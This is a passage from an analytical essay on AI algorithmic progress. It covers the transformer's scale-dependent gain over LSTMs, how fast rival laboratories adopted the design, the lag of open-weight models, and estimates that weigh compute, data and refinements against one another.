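They reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023 by multiplying four factors: 352 for the step from LSTMs to transformers, about 3.6 for Chinchilla scaling, 2 for mixture-of-experts designs (an estimate from other people's work) and 1.33 for the small refinements. Because gains multiply, they use logarithms to calculate each factor's share. The transformer's share is ln 352 / ln 3,360 = 5.86 / 8.12, or 72%, and adding the Chinchilla correction brings it to 88%.

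On this account, most of the progress in training efficiency since 2012 came in one large jump, from a single idea. But the first version of the study, using LSTMs of at most 11.2 million parameters, gave a total of 6,930, twice as much.

### Progress relative to what?

Scale-dependent gains also make progress harder to measure. Suppose that a company trains the same modern transformer design every year, with no new inventions, but uses 4.2 times as much compute each time, which is roughly how fast the compute of leading models has grown. The gain over an LSTM grows as C_new^0.39, where C_new is the transformer's compute, since 0.093/0.067 − 1 = 0.39. The company's models therefore become more efficient relative to an LSTM by a factor of 4.2^0.39, or about 1.7, each year, even though they show no algorithmic progress over the previous year's transformer.

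Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers. The models' gain over LSTMs grows exponentially, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2 because the team assumed it does not depend on scale. Someone who sees steady exponential progress against a fixed old baseline therefore cannot tell whether researchers are making new discoveries or an old one is becoming more useful as compute grows.

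A single idea whose advantage grows with scale, combined with steadily growing spending on compute, would produce the same smooth rise in efficiency that gradualists attribute to many small improvements. The jump's effects would also be gradual, since the advantage would grow from a factor of 7 to a factor of several hundred only over years, as budgets grew. Anyone following the field would have had time to notice it.

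Because the transformer's advantage grew with compute, the gains can't be credited entirely to either the idea or the compute. Without the transformer, the additional compute would have produced less progress, and without the additional compute, the transformer's advantage would have been a factor of perhaps 7 to 30 instead of hundreds.

### How far can one trust the extrapolation?

The largest training runs in the MIT experiment used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, judging by the models' sizes and the amount of text. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the leading models of 2025 used 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and growth of 4.2 times a year implies about 10²² for 2023. The figure of 352 therefore depends on extending the fitted lines to about 100,000 times more computation than in the largest runs. Nobody has trained an LSTM anywhere near that size, and the error bars on the exponents (±0.001 at most) only reflect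 how well the lines fit the measured range.

There is some reason to take small experiments seriously, because Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, reproduced several of the main results on language-model scaling with two-layer transformers that read only 100 tokens at a time. But when they trained on progressively simpler artificial text, the scaling exponents changed steadily. Since an exponent depends on the data as well as the design, a gap between two designs measured on one kind of text may be wider or narrower on another.

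In speech, for example, the gap is narrower in relative terms. If the gain on text was 7 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and then grew at the rate that Droppo and Elibol's speech exponents imply, it would reach only about 58 at 10²² FLOP, a sixth of the figure in the table.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this sensitivity by making the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller. The effect depends on the point around which the line turns. If the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP stays at its measured value, the total gain for 2023 ranges from 485 to 35,860, instead of 3,360. If the coefficients stay fixed instead, the range is 17 to 2.16 million, but the changed line no longer passes through the measured losses, so the first range is more informative. In both cases, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction together still account for most of the total.

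A 25% change, or 0.0065, is not extreme. In a 2024 study, Porian and colleagues found exponents from 0.092 to 0.106 for transformers alone, a spread of 0.014. Some of that variation would affect LSTMs equally and cancel out. Still, the size of the gain is uncertain by a factor of about ten in each direction, though the evidence that it grows with scale is much stronger.

The LSTM baseline is another weak point. The field spent years learning how to scale transformers, but the MIT team's final runs for every family took three days on eight GPUs. The team acknowledges that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the exponents. In 2025, a study found settings that let plain gradient descent nearly match Adam for transformers, though researchers had long believed it was much worse. The LSTM's settings also cut off its error signal after 32 tokens, while the transformer could learn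 from all 128 in the sequence.

The short sequences probably helped the LSTM, however. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs keep up with transformers early in a passage and fall behind later, and a 128-token sequence contains little of the later part. The gap might have been larger with passages of a thousand tokens or more, which later language models routinely processed.

The extrapolation conflicts most with the results of RNMT+, the recurrent translation model that matched the big transformer in 2018. Its French training took about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. At that compute, the fitted lines give the transformer a gain of about 47, but RNMT+ needed slightly fewer operations than the transformer.

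Several differences between the experiments could account for this. Sentences are short, so a recurrent network has less to remember, and translation depends heavily on a limited supply of translated text. RNMT+ also had attention from the decoder to every word of the source sentence, while the LSTM in the MIT study had no attention. Some of the factor of 352 may therefore come from attention, introduced in 2014, rather than from the transformer's removal of the recurrent network. Scaling up an LSTM with attention on ordinary text in the same way would help to separate the two effects. Until someone runs that test, the MIT figure is best read as the combined gain from the several steps between the plain LSTM and the transformer.

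### What if compute had stood still?

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the study's first version to estimate how fast algorithms would have improved on a fixed compute budget. That version gives a 21,400-fold efficiency gain over LSTMs between 2017 and 2025 with the actual growth in compute, but only a 155-fold gain with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Even on the fixed budget, almost all of the progress came from the transformer.

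Forethought also argues that the MIT study understates how much of the progress depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues gave mixture-of-experts designs a constant gain of 2. Two later studies found that this gain also grows with compute, but they disagree on its size. One estimated it at 7 at 10²² FLOP, and the other at 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP, a hundredth of the compute. A gain of 7 instead of 2 would raise the reconstructed total for 2023 to about 11,800 and lower the transformer's share of it from 72% to 63%, so a larger role for scale does not always mean a larger role for the transformer.

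Forethought thinks the evidence could point either way on how fast progress would be if compute stopped growing. Slower past progress on a fixed amount of compute suggests slower progress in future. But if each new level of compute makes new kinds of improvement possible, the past may be a poor guide, and researchers might find a great deal at a much higher level. All of this evidence concerns the loss in training on text. Forethought suspects that later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, also depend on scale, but has no clean measurements to show it.

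Gains that depend on scale also affect whether a single group can keep an insight to itself. Josephson expects organisations with a lot of compute to have an advantage, because an idea of this kind may look useless in a small test. Tom Davidson, a researcher who works on takeoff, objects that people can extrapolate from smaller experiments. The MIT study supports Davidson's point. None of its models had more than 29 million parameters, but the difference in slope was already plain because the team compared several sizes. Hestness and colleagues' advice to test architectures on small datasets would largely work with a series of sizes, but would fail with only one.

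More compute also makes an idea like the transformer harder to miss. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, researchers would soon have found it, because at that year's scale even a badly built one would have clearly beaten an LSTM, perhaps by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000.

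## How quickly did rival laboratories adopt it?

An inventor profits most from an idea while nobody else can use it. Google had the transformer to itself only briefly. Vaswani and colleagues put their paper online on 12 June 2017, and a week later Google released working code. Within 16 months, several of Google's largest rivals had published results from transformers of their own:

| Date | Months after the paper | Event |
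|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 0 | Google publishes the paper and the code |
| March 2018 | 9 | Microsoft reports record Chinese-English translation |
| June 2018 | 12 | OpenAI publishes its first GPT model |
| July 2018 | 13 | The translation company ModernMT has a transformer in its commercial service |
| October 2018 | 16 | Google publishes BERT; Facebook, Alibaba and Tencent do well with transformers in a translation competition |
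| April 2019 | 22 | The Chinese search company Baidu publishes ERNIE, a language model in the style of BERT |

These are dates of publication, so each laboratory must have started some months earlier.

Microsoft built a system on the transformer to translate Chinese news into English, and Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) claimed in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that it matched professional translators. By this they meant that human judges' scores for the machine and for the translators showed no statistically significant difference, which is easier to achieve with few judgements because a small sample can miss a real difference. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) re-examined the claim with the help of native speakers of both languages and found several problems in Microsoft's test data. The dispute matters little for the speed of adoption, because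 either way a competitor was claiming the record with Google's design nine months after its publication.

Facebook had more reason to resist, because its researchers had published ConvS2S, their own alternative to recurrent networks, a month before the transformer appeared. Yet little more than a year later, its main entry in the 2018 competition combined six self-attention models instead of using ConvS2S, and it came first in English-German translation.

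### The 2018 translation competition

The competition, known as WMT, is an annual event in which teams translate the same unseen news stories and human judges score the results. In 2017, most entries were due on 8 May and the Chinese ones by 22 May, according to WMT's *Shared Task* page. The transformer paper came out in June, so no team could have used the published design that year. The entry from SYSTRAN, a translation company, was typical of the time and used LSTM encoders and decoders with attention (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2017, *SYSTRAN Purely Neural MT Engines for WMT2017*).

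A year later, 35 teams took part. *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)* (Bojar, Federmann and colleagues, 2018) briefly describes each team's method. By a count of those descriptions, 23 teams used the transformer or self-attention, four used only other methods, and eight are unclear. The share using the transformer or self-attention was therefore at least 66%, and 85% among the teams whose method is clear, up from zero in the previous round.

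Some of the 23 teams still used recurrent networks alongside transformers. Edinburgh combined the two for Estonian and Finnish, and used only recurrent networks for its other languages. Cambridge combined two transformer-like models with a recurrent one, a convolutional one and an older phrase-based system.

The results gave the others a reason to switch to transformers. The competition had 14 contests, one for each direction of seven language pairs, and a transformer-based system had the highest average score in 12 of them. Anonymous commercial services, whose designs the organisers did not know, led the two Turkish contests. A single system was clearly ahead in five contests, and it was a transformer each time, although the system that won both Estonian contests had also trained on data from outside the competition. In the other nine, the judges' scores were too close to separate the leaders.

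A contest like this cannot isolate the effect of the design. Charles University's transformer scored 67.2 out of 100 from English to Czech and Edinburgh's recurrent system scored 60.6, but the teams also prepared their data differently. Most entrants added the same techniques, such as back-translation, which creates extra training pairs by machine-translating ordinary text into the source language. NiuTrans, a Chinese team that had the best score from Chinese to English, gained 2.3 to 3.8 BLEU points over its own baseline transformer by changing the model, combining up to 15 models, and reordering and correcting the output. That gain is about as large as the original transformer's lead over the best single systems in German.

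Google had demonstrated the transformer on translation, so adoption there was probably faster than elsewhere. ELMo, a widely used language model that the Allen Institute for AI published in February 2018, still relied on LSTMs. So did the OpenAI program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, nearly two years after the transformer paper.

### How OpenAI switched

OpenAI's language researchers moved faster than its game-playing team because the transformer fitted a project they had already begun. In April 2017, Alec Radford and two colleagues published an experiment in which a type of LSTM learned to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of the network's internal values tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although nobody had trained it to do so. The result suggested that a network could learn useful things about language only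 by predicting text, and that a better network might learn more.

Radford told *WIRED* in 2023 that after he began experimenting with the transformer, he made more progress in two weeks than in the previous two years. Ilya Sutskever, who had built the LSTM translator of 2014 and then co-founded OpenAI, said the same year that the team saw the day after the paper came out that the transformer dealt with the weaknesses of recurrent networks, and switched right away. Both men were recalling, six years later, a decision that had turned out very well, which may have made it seem more obvious than it was. But the dates are consistent with a quick switch, since the first GPT model came out a year after the paper and its training alone took a month on eight GPUs.

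Radford's team also replaced the transformer with an LSTM, kept the rest of the method the same, and compared the two on a range of language tasks. The LSTM's average score was 5.6 points lower, though it did better on one task. So by mid-2018 OpenAI had its own evidence, from a different problem, that the transformer's gain was real.

Four months later Google published BERT, which also learned from large amounts of plain text before being adapted to particular tasks. Google made one version the same size as OpenAI's model to compare the two, and BERT did better. It used the encoder half of the transformer and read text in both directions, which suited it to classifying text and answering questions about it but not to writing. Within 16 months of the transformer's publication, OpenAI had adopted Google's design and Google had improved on OpenAI's way of using it.

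### Why it was easy to copy

The most direct reason rival laboratories could adopt the transformer quickly is that Google released the tools for free. Kaiser (2017), in *Accelerating Deep Learning Research with the Tensor2Tensor Library*, announced a free collection of models, datasets and training settings, including the transformer and tuned settings for Adam, label smoothing and synchronous training. Chen and colleagues later found that techniques of this kind accounted for much of the transformer's early lead. Anyone who downloaded the library got them along with the design, without having to work them out from the paper.

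Trying the Transformer also took little computing. The announcement lists training times for several English-German systems, including SliceNet, another Google model, which was based on convolution. Multiplying each time by the number of GPUs gives the following totals.

| System | Training time | GPU-hours | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, small | 1 day on 1 GPU | 24 | 24.9 |
| ConvS2S | 18 days on 1 GPU | 432 | 25.1 |
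| Transformer, best | 3 days on 8 GPUs | 576 | 28.4 |
| MoE | 1 day on 64 GPUs | 1,536 | 26.0 |
| GNMT | 1 day on 96 GPUs | 2,304 | 24.6 |
| SliceNet | 6 days on 32 GPUs | 4,608 | 26.1 |

The GPUs were not all of the same type, so the hours are only roughly comparable. The 2017 paper reports training the best transformer for 3.5 days on eight GPUs, or 672 GPU-hours. If a GPU cost two dollars an hour to rent, that run would cost about $1,300 and the small one about $50. A university group could therefore check Google's central claim, and even the small model scored slightly above the standard GNMT system.

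Other groups soon wrote their own versions. Entrants to the 2018 competition trained transformers with at least four toolkits, including Tensor2Tensor and Marian, which Microsoft used.

Google released its Tensor2Tensor code under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to a copy of the documentation on Ecosyste.ms. The licence permits commercial use and includes a licence to any patents that the contributed code relies on. That protects people who use Google's code, but not necessarily a laboratory that writes its own. Google also received a United States patent on the design in October 2019, 28 months after the paper, but it is not known to have sued any competitor over it. By then so many companies used transformers that a lawsuit would have set Google against most of the industry, including firms with large patent collections of their own.

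Staff moves explain little of the transformer's early spread, though they are a common way for ideas to leak. All eight of the paper's authors eventually left Google, but mostly much later. Illia Polosukhin left in 2017 to found a start-up, and Aidan Gomez, who had been an intern, co-founded the language-model company Cohere in 2019. Five more left in 2021 or soon afterwards, including Łukasz Kaiser, who joined OpenAI after it had been building transformers for about four years. Llion Jones was the last to leave, in 2023.

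### Who gained from it

*The eight who scattered* repeats the usual criticism of Google, that it invented the foundation of modern AI "and could not hold the people who built it". The page lists the companies they went on to start or join, including Essential AI, Character.AI, Inceptive and Sakana AI. Jakob Uszkoreit, who first proposed the idea, said in 2024 that Google could realistically have had a model like GPT-3 in 2019 or 2020, and that the hard question was why it had done so little with what it had seen. OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020 and launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

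Google lost Noam Shazeer partly because of the delay. He had helped build a chatbot there that Google did not release, and he left in 2021 to co-found Character.AI. In 2024 Google brought him back through a licensing deal with Character.AI that was reportedly worth $2.7 billion.

Google describes the same years differently. It put transformers into products where the public did not notice them, and by late 2019 it was using BERT to interpret about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. When the press asked in 2023 about the staff who had left, Google said it was proud of the work and of the industry that grew out of it, and called the departures "bittersweet". Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, reportedly told employees in December 2022 that Google had to be more cautious than a start-up because a chatbot's errors would do more damage to its reputation. That reasonably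 explains why Google did not release a chatbot, but it is a less convincing reason for not training a much larger model privately, which Uszkoreit thought Google could have done.

OpenAI was the first company to scale up the transformer for generating text, but other companies became strong competitors. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, reached annualised revenue of over $65 billion by August 2026. Google, which invented the transformer, also caught up, though it did not take the lead. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In its May 2026 comparison, the best models from four companies were within about four points of one another: OpenAI's scored 159.4, Google's 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1.

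The value of an idea is therefore separate from how much of that value its inventor can keep, which economists call appropriability. Appropriability depends on how long the inventor has the idea to itself and how much it does with the idea in that time. Google had the transformer to itself for perhaps a year, counting the months of work before publication, and the compute-equivalent gain over the best recurrent systems was then somewhere between 3 and 9. If the MIT team's extrapolation is roughly right, the gain reached the hundreds only in the 2020s, when every large laboratory had the design.

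When a gain grows with compute, the laboratory with the most compute also benefits most, even if everyone knows the idea. By the MIT team's fitted exponents, a laboratory with ten times as much compute as another would get about 2.4 times as large a gain over an LSTM from the same published design. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that innovations like the transformer favour rich laboratories for this reason. So a large insight can widen the gap between competitors even when it is public, but the advantage will go to the laboratories that spend the most, which may not include the inventor.

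### Would it spread as fast now?

Leading laboratories now publish much less about how their models work, so a present-day equivalent of the transformer might come without a paper or code. The nearest recent case is the reasoning model, a language model that learns through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024 and kept most of the method secret. Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. Several other laboratories followed within months, some using several times less compute. Epoch AI estimates about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and speculatively guesses ten times that for o1.

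The copy came sooner than any of the prominent ones in 2018, although OpenAI had revealed far less than Google had. One reason may be that many more companies were now watching and had the staff and chips to respond. Another is what Epoch AI calls the "four minute mile" effect, in which other laboratories put serious effort into something once one has shown that it is possible. The name refers to the several runners who broke four minutes soon after the first one did. Similarly, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months despite limited public information.

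A laboratory that knows a rival's idea still needs time and compute to catch up. Even if it understood a new method on the day of release, it would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would make further progress in that time. Working out which details matter takes experiments, and Epoch AI notes that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. The two together spent less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. Rich laboratories also read the poorer ones' papers and can copy their methods.

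A broader measure is how far the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open model with the highest ECI score and found the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months. Over the same period, the open models were an average of 8 ECI points behind the best models, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

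The result depends on what "clearly better" means. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results. It used a generous test, counting an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's score has to be higher, the average lag is six months. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on its release on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so by the stricter test Kimi was at least five months behind at release.

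Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months from 2023 to October 2025, so by its own index the lag has grown slightly. Its *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of 6 to 7 months on hacking tasks in October 2026, and about 7 months on a test of spatial reasoning that uses photographs of furniture assembly. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled leading American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Both can be true, because a model can be close on widely used benchmarks and further behind on a specialised skill.

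Epoch AI gives two reasons why its four-month figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and closed laboratories don't always release their best models. Open models can also be less useful in practice than their test scores suggest. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, which is surely an exaggeration, but they think the open models of mid-2026 can do much of the coding work that companies pay for.

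Even an exact figure for the lag between two finished models would not measure how fast ideas spread, because the lag also reflects every other difference between them, including chips, data, money and release timing. If a training run takes three months, a four-month lag would leave only one month to learn the idea and make it work. That could mean ideas leak almost at once, or that open laboratories start training before they know what the leaders are doing.

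A lag can also be short even when the idea has not spread. A company can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice loosely known as distillation, and gain much of the ability without learning how the stronger model got it. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1 scored 93.9% on a set of mathematics problems, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 59.1% on difficult science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on outputs from its Claude models. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold but doubts that the reduction reaches tenfold.

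The open-model lag is also a poor measure of the gaps between the leading closed laboratories, which matter more for whether one of them could get far ahead. Their index scores were close in May 2026, but the index covers only released models. If a company found something as valuable as the transformer and used it only internally, for example to speed up its own research, competitors would have no launch to react to and no outputs to train on. The company's score would not reflect the gain until it released a model built with the discovery.

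## How much of the progress since 2017 came from compute, data and small refinements?

By the end of 2018, most of the leading language laboratories were using the transformer. Over the next eight years their models improved enormously. The compute, the training data and many details changed, but the design itself changed fairly little.

### The growth of compute

The big transformer of 2017 took an estimated 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. OpenAI never published the figure for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. A year later, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) used 10²⁵ FLOP as the compute budget of leading models, about 430,000 times the 2017 figure.

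The table compares this growth with the transformer's gain and gives each factor in orders of magnitude, where each order is a tenfold increase.

| | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, big transformer to a leading model of 2024 | 430,000 | 5.6 |
| Compute, big transformer to OpenAI's o1 (rough guess of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | 1.7 million | 6.2 |
| Compute, seven years of doubling every six months | 16,000 | 4.2 |
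| Transformer's gain, estimate of Ho and colleagues | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| Transformer's gain at 2023 scale, extrapolation of Gundlach and colleagues | 352 | 2.5 |

The first two rows exaggerate how fast the field was growing, because the 2017 transformer used little compute even for its time. Google's GNMT ensemble had used almost 50 times as much a year earlier. The third row uses the general trend instead, and compute still grew by more than the highest estimate of the transformer's gain. If the trend has held since 2024, the largest training runs of 2026 use about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

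Cheaper hardware accounts for only a small part of this growth. The number of operations that a dollar buys has risen by about 30% a year, or a factor of 6 over seven years. The remaining factor of about 2,600 on the trend came from spending more, on more chips running for longer. Hanson had expected AI to succeed when hardware got cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. Methods have since been run more vigorously, but mostly because companies were willing to pay for it.

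Developers' willingness to buy more chips depended partly on the transformer. Recurrent networks would have left many of the additional chips idle, and a company that expected little from a larger model would have had no reason to buy them. Ho and colleagues similarly say that their figure could understate the transformer's importance if the design gave developers a productive way to use compute. Adding logarithms treats the two contributions as independent, so it gives compute all the credit for growth that the transformer helped to justify.

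### Eight months to halve the compute

Ho and colleagues wanted to separate better methods from larger budgets across the whole field. They collected results for more than 400 language models on the Penn Treebank and two collections of Wikipedia text, and about 230 of them, from 2012 to 2023, came with enough information to use. They then fitted one formula to all of them:

L = A / N^α · e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + B / D^β · e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

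L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training text and Y the year of publication. Without the exponentials, this is the ordinary scaling law, in which loss falls as models and datasets grow. The exponentials represent algorithmic progress by making each parameter and token count for more every year.

The time in which data becomes twice as effective is T_D = (β/b) ln 2, and for parameters it is T_N = (α/a) ln 2. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the rates add:

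1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

If data became twice as effective every 12 months and parameters every 24, for example, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every 8 months. Eight months is also the headline result. The details changed between the March 2024 preprint and the version that Ho and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year:

| | Preprint (95% interval) | Conference version (90% interval) |
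|---|---|---|
| Halving time, preferred formula | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (3.3 to 11.3) |
| Halving time, several formulas together | 7.8 months (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 months (1.7 to 22.5) |
| Transformer's reduction of the loss | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| Transformer's compute-equivalent gain | 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7) | 9.6 (4.3 to 34.5) |
| Transformer's share of all algorithmic gains | 20% | 23% |

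At this rate, training would have become about 22,000 times as efficient from 2014 to 2023, the total that Gundlach and colleagues later set out to explain. Compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore supplied 6 of the 10.3 orders of magnitude in the combined gain, or 58%. Ho and colleagues warn that they never saw a 22,000-fold gain between any two models in their data. Nobody had trained an early model with enough compute for such a gain to show.

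They also divided up the improvement between particular pairs of models, using Shapley values. This method from game theory adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one reduces the loss. The conference version gives these shares, with the growth of models and datasets combined under scaling:

| From | To | Scaling | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 57% | 44% |
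| LSTM, 2016 | Transformer, 2018 | 83% | 18% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |
| Transformer, 2018 | Gopher (DeepMind, 2021) | 87% | 13% |

In the second row, algorithms account for only 18% of the improvement across the step that introduced the transformer. This share doesn't measure the transformer's own effect, because the formula behind it has no term for the transformer and assumes that methods improve at a steady rate. A jump between 2016 and 2018 can therefore only appear as two years of average progress. Ho and colleagues offer the shares as illustrations.

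They looked for a jump separately by letting the rate of progress change at the start of a chosen year. The difference was large for 2017, with faster progress afterwards, but usually marginal for the other years they tried between 2016 and 2020. They did not regard this as strong evidence of a speed-up, but said their data could not rule out a weaker one.

### Why one estimate gives 20% and another 72%

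To measure the contribution of the transformer itself, Ho and colleagues multiplied the loss of every transformer in the dataset by a constant, which they estimated from the data. The dataset had 103 transformers and 127 other models, most of them recurrent. In the preprint, the constant lowered the loss by 4.6%. Loss falls so slowly with compute in their fit that a developer would need 7.2 times the compute to get the same reduction without the transformer. Since ln 7.2 / ln 20,000 is 0.20, the transformer accounts for 20% of the total.

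The preprint also quotes Hernandez and Brown's factor of 61 for translation. That factor includes three years of other improvements, so it is consistent with the 7.2.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated a share of 72% because they used a gain of 352 for the transformer, where Ho and colleagues used 7.2, and a smaller total of 3,360. Changing only the transformer's gain raises the share from 20% to 59%, and the smaller total raises it to 72%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the gain, and it comes from an assumption about scale. Ho and colleagues gave transformers and recurrent networks the same scaling exponents, so the gain in the preprint rises only from 6.6 at 10²² FLOP to 7.2 at 10²⁵. Gundlach and colleagues fitted lines with different slopes, and their gain grows about sevenfold over the same range.

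Ho and colleagues had tried formulas in which the exponents could vary, and these predicted the performance of held-out models almost as well. Their data could not settle which kind of formula was right, because hardly anyone trains a large LSTM and publishes the result. A gap between LSTMs and Transformers that appears only at large scale would therefore be hard to detect in published models.

The estimate of 7.2 also leaves too much of the progress unexplained. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary of the study, values the Chinchilla correction at 8 to 16 months of progress, or a factor of 2 to 4. If the transformer supplied 7.2 and the correction 2 to 4, other improvements must have supplied a factor of roughly 760 to 1,500 to reach 22,000, and no list of known refinements comes near that. A transformer whose advantage grows with compute accounts for most of the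 gap, which is a good reason to prefer the higher share even though it rests on a long extrapolation.

### Whitfill's objection

The estimate of 22,000 may be too high. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that the formula assumes all laboratories have equally good algorithms in a given year. The quality varies between laboratories, which choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments.

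Suppose one company has better algorithms than its rival and cares only about releasing the leading model. It can lead with less data, so it uses less. In the published results, models trained on more data then look hardly better than those trained on less, and the estimate of β, the effect of data, comes out too small. Because the rate of progress is b/β, progress then looks faster than it was. If the companies with the best algorithms also have the largest datasets, the estimate of β comes out too large and progress looks slower than it was.

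Whitfill simulated the effect using the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' collection, with true progress set at 45% a year. The method gave an estimate of 16.5% when better algorithms tended to go with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they tended to go with less (−0.5). These estimates depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ, and he does not know whether the real correlation is positive or negative.

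His only evidence on the direction of the error is that controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues found about 0.04. Taken at face value, the gap means that they overstated the rate of progress by a factor of about nine. The halving time would be six years instead of eight months, and nine years of progress would bring less than a threefold gain.

The full factor of nine is hard to believe. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues set the formula aside and looked for later models that matched an older one with less compute. The halving times were 11.7 months in one series and 16.6 in another, longer than the headline estimate but far shorter than the six years that the factor of nine implies. Dividing by nine on a log scale would also shrink the transformer's own gain from 7.2 times to about 1.2, yet Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of about 7 times even in very small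 models. The exponents differ partly because the controlled experiments subtract a minimum loss and Ho's preferred formula does not, and leaving it out makes the exponent smaller. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass figure and says the two sets of results could differ for many reasons.

His correction would barely change the transformer's share, which would stay at about 20%. The fit uses the same exponents to convert both the transformer's gain and the total into compute, so a steeper curve shrinks both logarithms in the same proportion.

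### Better data

In a 2026 article for Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho, the study's first author, called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He gave his own paper's result as 3 times a year, with an interval from 1.5 to 64. Whitfill had also found a bug in the paper's code, but it made little difference to the numbers. Ho's best guess, based on all the published estimates and including later stages of training, was that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

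Ho then pointed out how strange that is. Almost six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek V3, so a tenfold gain each year would make the later model about a million times as efficient. Their architectures do not differ nearly enough to explain such a gain. He thinks two explanations are both partly right. One is that a few ideas, above all the transformer, become more valuable with scale. The other is that much of what people call algorithmic progress is better data.

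He credits Beren Millidge with the best case for data. Developers used to train on raw web text, and now they filter it heavily, write synthetic text aimed at the abilities they want, and pay experts for examples. Surge AI, a company that sells such examples, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture as Meta's much older Llama 2 but does far better on benchmarks. Distillation can also greatly reduce the compute needed. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of the compute. But distillation needs a larger model to learn from, so it is better for making copies that need less compute than for improving on the most capable models.

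An experiment published in September 2026 estimated how much compute, data and refinements each contributed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters picked a public collection of training text and a published recipe for building and training a model, from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's. They trained models on combinations of recipe and text, with compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Loss isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different texts, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

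At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes over the same period gave a 3.7-fold gain, so data supplied 66% of the total on a log scale. The oldest text, about 9 billion tokens, came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest came from scrapes of the whole web, filtered with classifiers trained to predict which pages would help.

Every recipe in the experiment was a transformer, so the factor of 3.7 measures only the refinements. The experimenters add several cautions about the two factors:

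- Some refinements may help only at large scale or with long texts, so 3.7 may be too low. The largest budget was about a millionth of a frontier model's.
- Small models have little capacity to waste, so careful filtering probably helps them more than it helps large ones. For a large model, 12.0 may therefore be too high.
- The experimenters tuned the training settings only to a limited extent, which makes the factor for recipes more uncertain than their error bars suggest.
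- Benchmarks on coding or problem-solving would probably have rewarded different work on the data.

The Pile, a later collection that mixes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the Reddit-based text on these benchmarks. Old data with an old recipe needed about 15 times the compute of new data with a new recipe, far less than the 44 times expected if the separate gains multiplied (12.0 × 3.7). The ranking of data above recipes is therefore more trustworthy than the ratio between them.

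This experiment and Ho and colleagues' study also measure progress differently. Loss on a fixed set of Wikipedia articles improves only slightly when developers add carefully chosen textbooks and exam questions, whereas benchmark scores can improve a lot. Much of the gain from data therefore probably comes on top of the 22,000.

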